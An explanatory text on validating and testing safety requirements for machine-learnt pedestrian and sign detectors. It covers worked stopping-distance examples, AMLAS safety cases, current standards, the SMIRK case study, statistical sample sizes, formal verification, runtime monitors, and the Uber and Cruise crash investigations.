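The pedestrian detector that Gauerhof and colleagues studied had to miss a person in no more than one in five frames of a video sequence. The following example tests that requirement with invented figures. A car travels at 40 km/h, and its camera takes ten images a second. A man steps out from behind a bus shelter onto the crossing when the car is 18 metres away. He takes five seconds to cross, so he appears in 50 frames and the detector may miss him in ten. The planner brakes at 6 m/s² once the detector has reported him in two successive frames, and keeps braking until the car stops, which takes 10.3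 metres. (The example ignores the time the brakes take to build up force.)

| Which ten frames the detector misses | Braking begins after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every fifth frame, starting with the first | 0.2 seconds | The car stops 5.5 metres short |
| The last ten | 0.1 seconds | The car stops 6.6 metres short |
| The first ten | 1.1 seconds | The car hits him at 26 km/h |
| Every other frame from the first, until it has missed ten | No braking before impact | The car hits him at 40 km/h |

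The miss rate is 20 per cent in every row. The last row has the worst result, even though the detector never misses two consecutive frames, because the planner never receives the two consecutive detections it needs.

The outcome depends on the first seven frames, since the car cannot stop in time if it begins braking later. The detector can produce 128 patterns of hits and misses in those frames, and 34 of them contain no two successive hits. The requirement allows all 34, but each ends in a collision, the mildest at walking pace.

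A team that tried only a few random patterns could easily overlook this. Only two of the 41 possible starting frames for a single block of ten misses cause a collision, so ten runs with the block placed at random would show no collision about 60 per cent of the time. In real traffic, the dangerous position is also a likely one, because the shelter partly hides the man in the first few frames. There are few patterns that matter, so the team should simulate all of them.

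The requirement can also mean that the detector may miss at most one of *any* five successive frames. Under this reading, the car always stops at least 4 metres short. Two engineers could therefore agree on the wording while one of them had a dangerous interpretation in mind.

The stricter reading is safe here but requires more than the planner needs, so it would reject some adequate detectors. A better requirement would be that when someone steps onto the crossing, the detector reports them in two successive frames among the first seven. The team could instead change the planner to brake after any two detections. This would deal with the alternating misses, but it would not help when the detector misses the person in the first ten frames, and it would cause more needless braking.

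#### Evidence from injected errors

In the car-following and laser-sensor experiments described earlier, researchers also injected perception errors into simulated cars. Their results also suggest that an average miss rate is a poor guide to safety, but both studies examined the effects of errors in general. To validate a specific requirement, a team has to start from its wording and inject errors at the limit the requirement allows.

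The artificial detector should make all the permitted kinds of error in the same runs, because errors that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, a false alarm might make the car brake when nobody is there, and the planner might then release the brakes just as the detector misses a real pedestrian. A simulation that tested misses and false alarms separately would never produce this sequence.

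Simulation cannot reveal an assumption that its builders share. If every simulated pedestrian uses the crossing, no run will show what happens when someone crosses elsewhere. The artificial detector also starts from the simulator's list of pedestrians, so it cannot show that the team defined "pedestrian" too narrowly. The expert reviewers should therefore check the list of scenarios as well as the requirements.

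### Recording the reasons in the safety case

AMLAS provides a template for this part of the safety case. It uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which broad claims branch into narrower ones until evidence supports each of them. The main claim is that the model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to the component. Two narrower claims support it:

- The ML safety requirements are a valid development of the component safety requirements.
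- The model satisfies the ML safety requirements.

Test results for the trained model support only the second claim. To support the first, engineers cite the records of the review and the simulations and attach two written justifications. In one, they explain the translation, including any difficulties. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, engineers might explain how distances on the road became regions of pixels in an image. In the other, they explain why the chosen validation methods were sufficient.

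The explanation of the translation must also list anything in the component's requirements that the ML safety requirements do not fully cover. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a limit on a detector's response time. Response time depends on the computer that runs the detector, so engineers cannot fully specify or test it using the model alone. They return the requirement to the system safety process and test it once the model is running on its real hardware. The wildfire team did much the same with its time limit for alerts. Without a written record of each handover, the model's developers and the system engineers may each assume that the other group is dealing with the requirement.

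The safety case also records AMLAS's assumption that the component safety requirements are correct, so the claim of validity covers only their translation. Bloomfield and colleagues use "valid" more broadly, for requirements that make the risk of operating the system tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If the component safety requirement allows a car to approach a hidden kerb too fast, a faithful translation of it will satisfy AMLAS but fail this broader test. The safety case for the whole car has to address that problem.

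Bloomfield and colleagues add that it may be hard to convert a model's score on a trial data set into the failure probability that a conventional risk assessment uses. The justification for a threshold has to connect the two, and if it is written confidently, readers can miss that it doesn't.

#### A weak and a strong justification

A safety case for the detector at the bus shelter might contain this paragraph:

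> The requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian in up to 20 per cent of frames. The camera takes ten images a second, so the system has many opportunities to detect each person. Published detectors achieve similar rates. Experts reviewed the requirement and agreed that it was appropriate.

Every sentence in the paragraph could be true and the car could still hit the man at 40 km/h. The paragraph does not connect the 20 per cent figure to a stopping distance or to the planner's rule. The comparison with published detectors shows what detectors can achieve, which may not be enough to control the hazard. A reader also cannot tell who the experts were or what they considered.

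A stronger version gives reasons that a reader can check:

The detector shall report anyone who steps onto the crossing in two successive frames among the first seven, because the planner needs two successive detections before it brakes. At 40 km/h on a dry road, the car takes 10.3 metres to stop. If a person steps out 18 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 7.7 metres, which it covers in 0.69 seconds. The seventh frame arrives after 0.6 seconds. The team simulated all 128 patterns of detection in the first seven frames. The car stopped in time in the 94 that met the requirement and hit the person in the other 34. On a wet road, with braking of 5 m/s², the limit falls to six frames. The requirement does not protect a person who steps out less than 17 metres ahead. The team has returned that case to the system engineers, who must limit the car's speed wherever something hides the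 kerb.

A critic can now dispute one figure without rejecting the rest. The 18-metre figure needs evidence, such as measurements of how far away drivers can see people at real crossings. The justification must also state how often the detector is allowed to fall short of the requirement, and the team has to derive this rate from the risk target. The simulation cannot supply it, because it shows which patterns are dangerous but not how often a real detector will produce them.

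### What the standards ask for

Bloomfield and colleagues count compliance with standards as part of the evidence that a set of requirements is complete, but compliance alone is not enough. They warned in 2021 that a developer could follow all the available guidance and still be unsure whether it covered good practice. Standards bodies have since written guidance specifically for machine learning, but in October 2026 much of it was unfinished or under revision.

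#### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies". These include an inadequate specification of what the vehicle should do, as well as inadequate specification or performance of its electronic parts. A manufacturer therefore cannot meet the standard's aim just by showing that a detector meets its requirements, because the requirements themselves may be inadequate. The second edition has been at the working-draft stage since 3 July 2026.

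The companion document for AI is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which concentrates on machine learning in production vehicles. ISO can issue a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) sooner than a full international standard and with less agreement among its members. The document describes safety-related properties that manufacturers can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. According to the summary of the draft, its framework includes deriving suitable safety requirements for the function, checking the quality and completeness of data, and gathering evidence for the safety argument. It does not cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail, so a team with a pedestrian detector still has to work out what the properties mean for its own model.

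ISO has marked the 2024 document for revision and is starting a series of full standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which entered ISO's work programme on 7 October 2026, will contain general requirements for any kind of AI, and later parts will add detail for methods such as machine learning. Work on a separate technical report that applies the 2024 document to automotive examples began in June 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. A manufacturer that starts designing a car now may have to justify it under different documents by the time it goes on sale.

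#### Aviation

European aviation has draft guidance on AI and is preparing rules. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on the proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI. The second issue covered systems that assist people or work with them. The third adds advanced automation, where the user may be elsewhere or absent during the operation. Valid written requirements matter most in these systems, because there may be nobody present to make up for what the requirements leave out.

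The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules need a separate process. In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. These specifications provide a general framework. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that EASA would make a second proposal in 2026, applying the framework to particular areas of aviation.

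SAE International and EUROCAE have missed their June 2026 target for their joint standard on machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983 / ED-324. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft and gives a new target of 31 December 2026.

Its title has also become more modest. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called it a "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval", and the working group now calls it "Development and Assurance considerations". The contents are not necessarily weaker, but applicants will need to check which parts a regulator treats as mandatory.

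The committee had planned the accompanying document on use cases for the second quarter of 2026, but the target is now 30 June 2027. A volume of supporting information has the same target date. If EUROCAE keeps to these dates, applicants will have the standard for six months before they have its published examples.

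## Testing whether the model meets its requirements

Once a team has validated its requirements, it can test a trained model against them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a complete safety case for a learnt driver-assistance component. SMIRK brakes a car automatically when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Researchers from RISE Research Institutes of Sweden and several engineering firms built the example because they wanted to study such a safety case and found no open one. They published the software, 185 gigabytes of images, the requirements and the test results. They believe this is the first complete use of AMLAS by people who did not help write the method.

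### How SMIRK works and what it must do

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. It makes each braking decision in five steps:

1. A radar detects an object ahead. If the car would reach it in less than four seconds, the radar software asks for a check.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, judges whether the object resembles those in the training images.
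4. Fixed rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the object passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives on a single-lane country road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

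At the system level, SMIRK must start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into two ML safety requirements. The component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar estimates less than four seconds to a collision, and it must reject false detections of objects unlike those in its training data.

Six performance requirements supply the numbers. Within 80 metres, the component must:

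- identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93 per cent;
- produce false positives in no more than 0.1 per cent of images;
- miss a pedestrian in at most one image out of five, in 99 per cent of all runs of five successive images;
- place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.

It must also miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and process at least ten images a second.

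Four robustness requirements apply within 50 metres. The component must work in every situation in the ODD, and must identify pedestrians in any upright pose and whatever their size or appearance. Reviewers added the requirements on size and appearance during a formal inspection of the document. The requirements do not cover people sitting or lying on the road.

None of the detection limits comes from a risk target. The 93 per cent limit is an illustrative figure from the AMLAS guidance, and the team adapted the limits on position and on runs of five images from Gauerhof and colleagues. Earlier research on monitors for neural networks inspired the limits of 7 and 0.1 per cent. The team took the four-second trigger from an existing braking system but checked it against braking distances. The tests can therefore show whether SMIRK meets its requirements, but not whether its level of risk is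 acceptable.

### Test data from a simulator

The team placed each of the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue in 616 scenarios, varying its speed, direction of movement and distance from the car. It added 100 scenarios with simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, to represent objects that should not trigger braking. The car stood still while the camera recorded.

The team divided the figures among three data sets. Developers trained the networks on two men and a woman, and ran their own tests on a different man and woman. Engineers from a separate company ran the final test, which used a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom had appeared in the other two sets.

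This division is much better than a random split of the images. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so a random split would put almost the same picture in both the training and test sets, and a model could score well by memorising it.

Separate data also exposed a poorly chosen setting. The developers set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448, which gave false positives in 0.1 per cent of the images they used to choose it. In their next set of images, the rate was 0.42 per cent, four times the limit. Even that figure looks better than it should, because about 96 per cent of those images contained a pedestrian. Nearly all the false positives were cones and spheres, and they amount to more than 10 per cent of the images without a pedestrian. (This last calculation is not in the paper.)

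A test set stays independent only until developers use its results. If they retrain the model after seeing which test images it missed, those images have influenced the model, and the retrained version must be tested on new ones. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A test with 95 per cent confidence gives a model that falls just short of the requirement a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a team tries 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

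### The requirement that SMIRK did not meet

The final test contained 208,884 images. The table gives the results for four of the performance requirements, with and without the anomaly detector.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres | 0.21%, fails | 0.015% |
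| At most one miss in five images, in 99% of runs | 99.9% | 97.7%, fails |

SMIRK met the other two requirements easily. Its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and it never took more than 52 milliseconds to process an image.

The team concluded that the complete component met every requirement. For runs of five images, however, the team's results are based on a limit of 3 per cent failures, while the written requirement allows only 1 per cent. SMIRK's failure rate of 2.3 per cent is therefore too high under the written requirement. Neither version meets all the requirements as written, because the detector alone produces too many false positives and adding the anomaly detector causes too many repeated misses.

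The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt picture suggests an unfamiliar object. In the final test it rejected every cube and pyramid that the first network had identified as a pedestrian. It also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

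A single miss cannot break the limit on runs of five, so many of the new misses must have been close together. SMIRK's design makes this likely, because once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, the system ignores that object in all later images. One wrong rejection can therefore make the system repeatedly miss a pedestrian whom the pedestrian detector correctly identifies.

### What the average hides

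The team reported results for separate groups of pedestrians, and these show where the new misses occurred.

| Pedestrian in the final test | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The team rechecked the requirements for children alone, who seemed to be the worst case. Nearly all the children SMIRK missed were more than 80 metres away, where a child covers very few pixels and the requirements do not apply. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the child in only 0.8 per cent of images.

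SMIRK had most trouble detecting the construction worker. The paper gives no separate miss rate for him within 50 metres, but its other figures allow an estimate. At least 2,591 of the 2,927 misses at that range were his, and he appears in about 29,000 of the images, so SMIRK missed him about 9 per cent of the time. That exceeds the 7 per cent limit and is hard to reconcile with the requirement to identify people whatever their appearance. The problem doesn't show in the average miss rate of 3.2 per cent because SMIRK rarely missed the other two pedestrians.

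The paper labels this group "male pedestrians", but the group contains only one figure. None of the three people in the training images wore work clothes, so the anomaly detector probably rejected him because of his work clothes rather than his sex. A team that read only the label might collect more pictures of men in suits, which would not help.

SMIRK also missed 22 per cent of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture as they entered or left the camera's view. Such cases made up only 0.5 per cent of the images, so they hardly affected the average, but the car may need to stop for a person who enters the picture at close range.

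Testers should choose such groups before they see the results, based on the hazard analysis, the technology's known weaknesses and which groups of people might be less well protected. They then need enough examples of each group to apply the limit to it separately.

### Tests of the whole system

The team also ran the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape, then repeated them all with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23.

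In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it hit her at 58 km/h, almost exactly its initial speed. Both count as passes because the system requirement is only that SMIRK start to brake.

The test measurements do not explain the second collision. If the car had slowed as sharply as in the first, it would have hit her at about 42 km/h. SMIRK recorded no delay between the radar's warning and the start of braking, but that measurement begins when the radar first reports less than four seconds to a collision, so it would not show whether the radar reported her late.

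### What a simulated result supports

These results are good evidence about SMIRK in its own simulated world, but they do not provide a miss rate for real roads. They also show that a team can follow AMLAS from start to finish, and reveal a conflict between two requirements that the team might not have found without testing.

The researchers acknowledge gaps in the testing. Apart from moving clouds, hardly anything in the scenery changed between scenarios, and the scenes contained only what someone had put there. SMIRK only had to ignore five shapes, whereas a real detector would have to ignore signposts, shadows, animals and bushes. Every pedestrian gave the same radar signal, and every shape gave a simpler one. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that two simulators could give considerably different results for very similar scenarios.

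RISE's *SMIRK*, the project's public page, states that nobody should ever use the software in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the risks that machine learning introduces and assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262. The researchers hoped that others would move SMIRK to different simulators and extend its ODD. Either change would be a useful test of the safety case, which should show what evidence still holds and what the team must collect again.

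### The rule of three

SMIRK started to brake in all 25 scenarios. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three, a shortcut for the calculation that gave 59 images for a recall of 95 per cent. The exact calculation gives a limit of 11 per cent for 25 trials. The failure rate on the road could be higher than that, because the team chose the scenarios to cover pairs of conditions and did not draw them at random from real driving.

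The runway-sign detector needs far more evidence. Under the assumptions used earlier, it may systematically miss at most a share of 0.00015 of signs. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers need:

3 / 0.00015 = 20,000 distinct signs

The detector must not systematically miss any of the 20,000 signs. If it misses one, the number of signs needed rises to about 32,000, and if it misses two, to about 42,000. As with the stop-sign images, the team should plan for a larger test, because even a detector that misses a third of the permitted share has a 37 per cent chance of completing a 20,000-sign test without a miss.

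If each airport had 40 such signs, the team would have to film at 500 airports. It may be able to reuse some signs, depending on what causes the misses. If low sun causes them, filming the same sign on a cloudy day is a new test, but if faded paint causes them, a second visit adds almost nothing.

#### Why more frames do not help

Filming each sign for longer does not help either. Survey statisticians have a formula for groups of similar measurements. If each group contains m measurements with a correlation of r, then N measurements are worth only:

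N / (1 + (m − 1) r)

An approach to a runway sign produces 12 images. They count as about 1.1 independent images if r is 0.9, and as exactly one if r is 1.

SMIRK's final test has the same limitation. Its 202,712 pedestrian images came from 1,848 scenarios, about 110 images from each, and each image showed one of three figures. The test therefore provides very little evidence about differences between people, although it provides a lot about different distances and directions.

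*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* calculates a sample size for a less demanding question, the average miss rate in single images. Pai took half the gap between his limits for testing and use, 1.2 percentage points, as the largest acceptable difference between the measured rate and the true one, and allowed a chance of 1 in 1,000 that the difference would be larger. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the data:

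n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, n must be at least 26,393 images. Pai calls this figure pessimistic and notes that other methods could reduce it. A normal approximation gives about 6,800 images for a miss rate near 10 per cent.

In either case, the images have to be independent. A team that took 26,393 images at 12 per approach would have filmed only about 2,200 approaches. Even with independent images, meeting the single-image limit would leave the 0.00015 figure untested.

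Most teams will not be able to test on 20,000 signs. They can instead look for evidence that systematic misses have few causes and test each cause directly, or add a second source of information so that the detector's limit can be less strict. Counting thousands of frames from a few hundred signs as a large sample would only hide the shortage of signs.

### Adding uncertainty to a score

A recall of 90 per cent measured on 20 pedestrians is much weaker evidence than the same recall measured on 2,000, but a table of results often shows the two identically. The simplest remedy is to report a confidence interval. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) uses subjective logic, a form of probability that represents missing evidence explicitly. It applies this logic to "contracts" in which a component guarantees a level of performance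 as long as its inputs satisfy stated assumptions.

Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, a common version sets them as follows:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

If a detector finds 18 pedestrians out of 20, belief is 0.82, disbelief 0.09 and uncertainty 0.09. If it finds 1,800 out of 2,000, belief rises to 0.90 and disbelief to 0.10, while uncertainty falls almost to zero.

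The method can also include doubts that a larger sample does not remove. Suppose reviewers give a weight of 0.8 to the claim that the test images resemble real traffic. Multiplying the result from the larger sample by 0.8 reduces belief to 0.72 and disbelief to 0.08, and the remaining 0.20 becomes uncertainty. An ordinary confidence interval leaves out this doubt because it assumes the sample is representative.

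The weakness is that somebody has to choose the 0.8. Writing it down at least lets critics challenge it, but putting a judgement through a formula can make it look like a measurement. Pai adds that the work proposes using such evaluations to help set target values but does not explain how to derive those values from a safety objective.

### What formal verification can prove

A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, even if the set is infinite. For a neural network h and an image x, a typical property is:

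h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

To prove that no small change to an image, of any pattern, can alter the network's answer, many verification programs calculate with ranges instead of single values. Suppose part of a network computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the network reports a pedestrian whenever the result is above 0.4, it will do so for every permitted combination of a and b.

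The ranges can become too wide to be useful. For example, a − a is always zero, but a program that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers until the program can no longer prove a property that is true. Exact methods avoid this, but the computation they need can grow enormously with the size of the network.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of experimental networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million adjustable values. Its developers chose testing over formal verification because they considered testing substantially more mature for networks of this kind.

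Another approach handles larger networks by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking the network's most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used this to guarantee correct answers, with high statistical confidence, for 49 per cent of images from a large public collection. The guarantee covered changes with a total size of up to 0.5, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about a third of one brightness step out of 255, far less than the change caused by a raindrop on the lens.

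Verification tools have improved since then, and researchers have compared them in an annual competition since 2020. But even with faster tools, a proof of stability has two limits. It covers only images close to x, so proofs for 1,000 test images do not cover the other scenes the detector will meet on the road. It also does not show that the detector's answer is correct. If the detector misses a pedestrian in x, the proof guarantees that it will miss her in every image close to x as well.

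#### Why nobody can prove "detects every pedestrian"

To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, a verifier would need to check this statement:

h(x) = yes for every image x that shows a pedestrian

The program needs a mathematical definition of the images that show a pedestrian. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe "pedestrian" as an "inherently unspecifiable concept", and better verification software will not supply a definition. Any program written to decide which images belong in the set would itself be a pedestrian detector, so the proof would show only that this detector agrees with the model.

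This difficulty did not arise for the aircraft networks because their inputs were already numbers with clear meanings. For example, one property covered the case where another aircraft was distant and much slower, and engineers could state both conditions as limits on distance and speed.

Developers of a pedestrian detector can still prove narrower properties. The partial specifications described earlier, such as the rule that a slightly darker image must give the same answer, are good candidates. Developers could also try to prove that the detector finds one simulated figure at every position in a range, although the result would apply only to that figure and that simulator.

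Formal verification is often more useful for the conventional software around the model than for the model itself. Engineers can define "brake after two successive detections" exactly and prove that the planner always does it. The safety case then needs test evidence for the detections.

### Monitoring the assumptions in service

Test results apply only under the test's conditions, so Pai expects the surrounding system to ensure that the model receives only inputs from its stated domain. A runtime monitor is software that checks a written assumption while the system is running.

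The table suggests monitors for some of the assumptions in the earlier examples.

| Written assumption | Check in service | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays within its ODD | Compare the speed, position and rain sensor with the stated limits | A patch of fog that no sensor measures |
| Objects resemble those in the training images | Use an anomaly detector | A familiar-looking person whom the model still misses |
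| Hidden people step out at no more than 2 metres per second | Measure the speed of people who emerge | The first fast runner, whom it measures too late |
| The detector reports a person in two successive frames among the first seven | Look back after each detection to see when the person first came into view | A person whom the detector never reports |

A monitor's position in the system affects which errors it can correct. SMIRK's anomaly detector runs only after the first network has reported a pedestrian, so it can cancel a detection but cannot recover a missed pedestrian.

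The monitor also could not check both the surroundings and individual objects at once. When the team gave it the whole camera image, it showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, which are outside the ODD, but it could not pick out a cone. It recognised the shapes when given only the area around the object, but at close range it was still so unreliable that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. A vehicle that needed both checks would probably need two monitors, each with its own requirements and tests.

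Alarms are also hard to trust when the problems they detect are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 comes from outside the ODD, and a monitor flags 99 per cent of those images and 1 per cent of the others. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms are then correct. At ten images a second, it would raise about six false alarms a minute. Requiring several alarms in a row would help if the false ones were independent, but they may repeat from frame to frame, as misses do.

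Monitors can also look for gradual changes across a fleet if engineers choose a quantity that changes noticeably. If the share of runway signs missed altogether doubled from 2 to 4 in 10,000, the operator would expect only two extra misses in 10,000 taxi operations and might not notice for years. But if the miss rate in single images doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, 100 approaches would produce about 240 missed images instead of 120. The operator would need a map of the signs to count these misses, because the detector's output does not show them.

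The team must also specify what the system does after an alarm. SMIRK does not brake, which may be acceptable when an attentive driver can still do so. In a car without a driver, the same response could remove the pedestrian's only protection. Such a car might instead be required to slow down until another sensor has identified the object, and the team would have to test that response as thoroughly as the detector.

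## Accidents and recalls that exposed an unstated requirement

A team can only test a model against written requirements. If one is missing, the model can pass every test, and the gap may first appear on a public road. American investigators and regulators have documented several such cases at the self-driving car developers Uber, Cruise and Waymo, in enough detail to trace where each gap arose.

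A failure can begin at any of five steps:

- Nobody listed a decision that a driver makes.
- The team listed the decision but defined a term in it wrongly.
- The team chose a wrong number.
- The team left out a condition that limits when the requirement applies.
- The requirement was sound, and the finished system did not meet it.

The official documents mostly describe designs and behaviour and seldom quote the developers' requirements, so working out at which of these steps a failure occurred usually takes some inference.

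### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, with a test operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

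| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Stationary and travelling along the next lane, alternating |
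| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software starts a gentle slowdown |

Two design choices explain the wrong predictions. The software predicted an object's path partly from a "goal" assigned to its class. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary, and a pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the classification, so each change erased the evidence that the woman was moving steadily across the road.

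According to the NTSB's fuller description, the software could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks, and could predict a crossing from their measured speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian, and in one passage the NTSB links that misclassification to the missing crosswalk.

A driver who sees a shape moving across the road ahead slows down before working out whether it is a cyclist or a person on foot. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards the site at night and could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres). The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The missing requirement was roughly that the system predict the path of any moving object from its earlier positions, whatever its class and wherever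 it crosses the road.

Uber deliberately built in the delay before braking. It defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act, without alerting her that the delay had begun. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber said it was concerned that, without the delay, false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

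The operator looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures to prevent their complacency as contributing factors.

The delay probably mattered less than the predictions that came before it. The car was about 50 metres from the point of impact with 2.6 seconds left, according to a rough calculation that uses the NTSB's figures but was not made by the agency. It needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits, so a correct prediction at that moment could still have saved her. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres away and could not stop in time. Braking at once would have reduced the speed at impact only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, because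 the software increased braking force slowly.

Uber had changed all of this by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. It no longer delayed braking, it braked even if it could only soften an impact, and it could build up braking force four times as fast. Uber also kept the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking on, which it had previously disabled to avoid interference between radars. Each car now carried two people and drove no faster than 25 mph.

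Uber simulated the crash with the new software and reported that the car would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. Uber ran this test itself, on the crash it had studied most closely, so the result shows that it repaired this fault but is little evidence about other faults. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it was then testing at 25 mph, and the original worry was about a car travelling at up to 45 mph.

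### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After one of them dragged a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, Cruise commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timelines from the two reports.

A woman crossing against the signal stopped in the lane beside the Cruise car when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car, which had nobody inside, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

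The car pulled over because its software had wrongly recorded the collision as a side impact. The software tracked the woman only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before contact. As she reached the front bumper, the car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, then began a manoeuvre meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of another crash. An error about the car's own position also contributed, according to Carrier Management's (2024) account of Exponent's findings.

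The car stopped the second time partly by luck. A wheel spun against the woman's legs, and the software responded to the loss of grip by slowing the car to a halt. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

Exponent acknowledged that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Driving manuals don't need to explain this to people, but a requirement for the software might say that after a collision the car must stay still unless the system has established that nobody is under or against it. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before it moved. They connected within about five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over.

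Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles in November 2023. In its account, quoted in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's closing summary, *Automated Driving System* (2025), Cruise described the defect as pulling over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response" and said that the car would have remained stationary with the update. Cruise has since ceased operations, so the update was never tested for long on public roads.

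Koopman finds two more gaps in the seconds before the impact. While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's own lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learnt model predicted that she would be clear before it arrived. The prediction was right, but a careful driver would not speed up towards somebody on a crosswalk. Koopman considers the behaviour inconsistent with California's traffic law, though this is open to dispute because the law requires drivers to slow down or take other action "as necessary".

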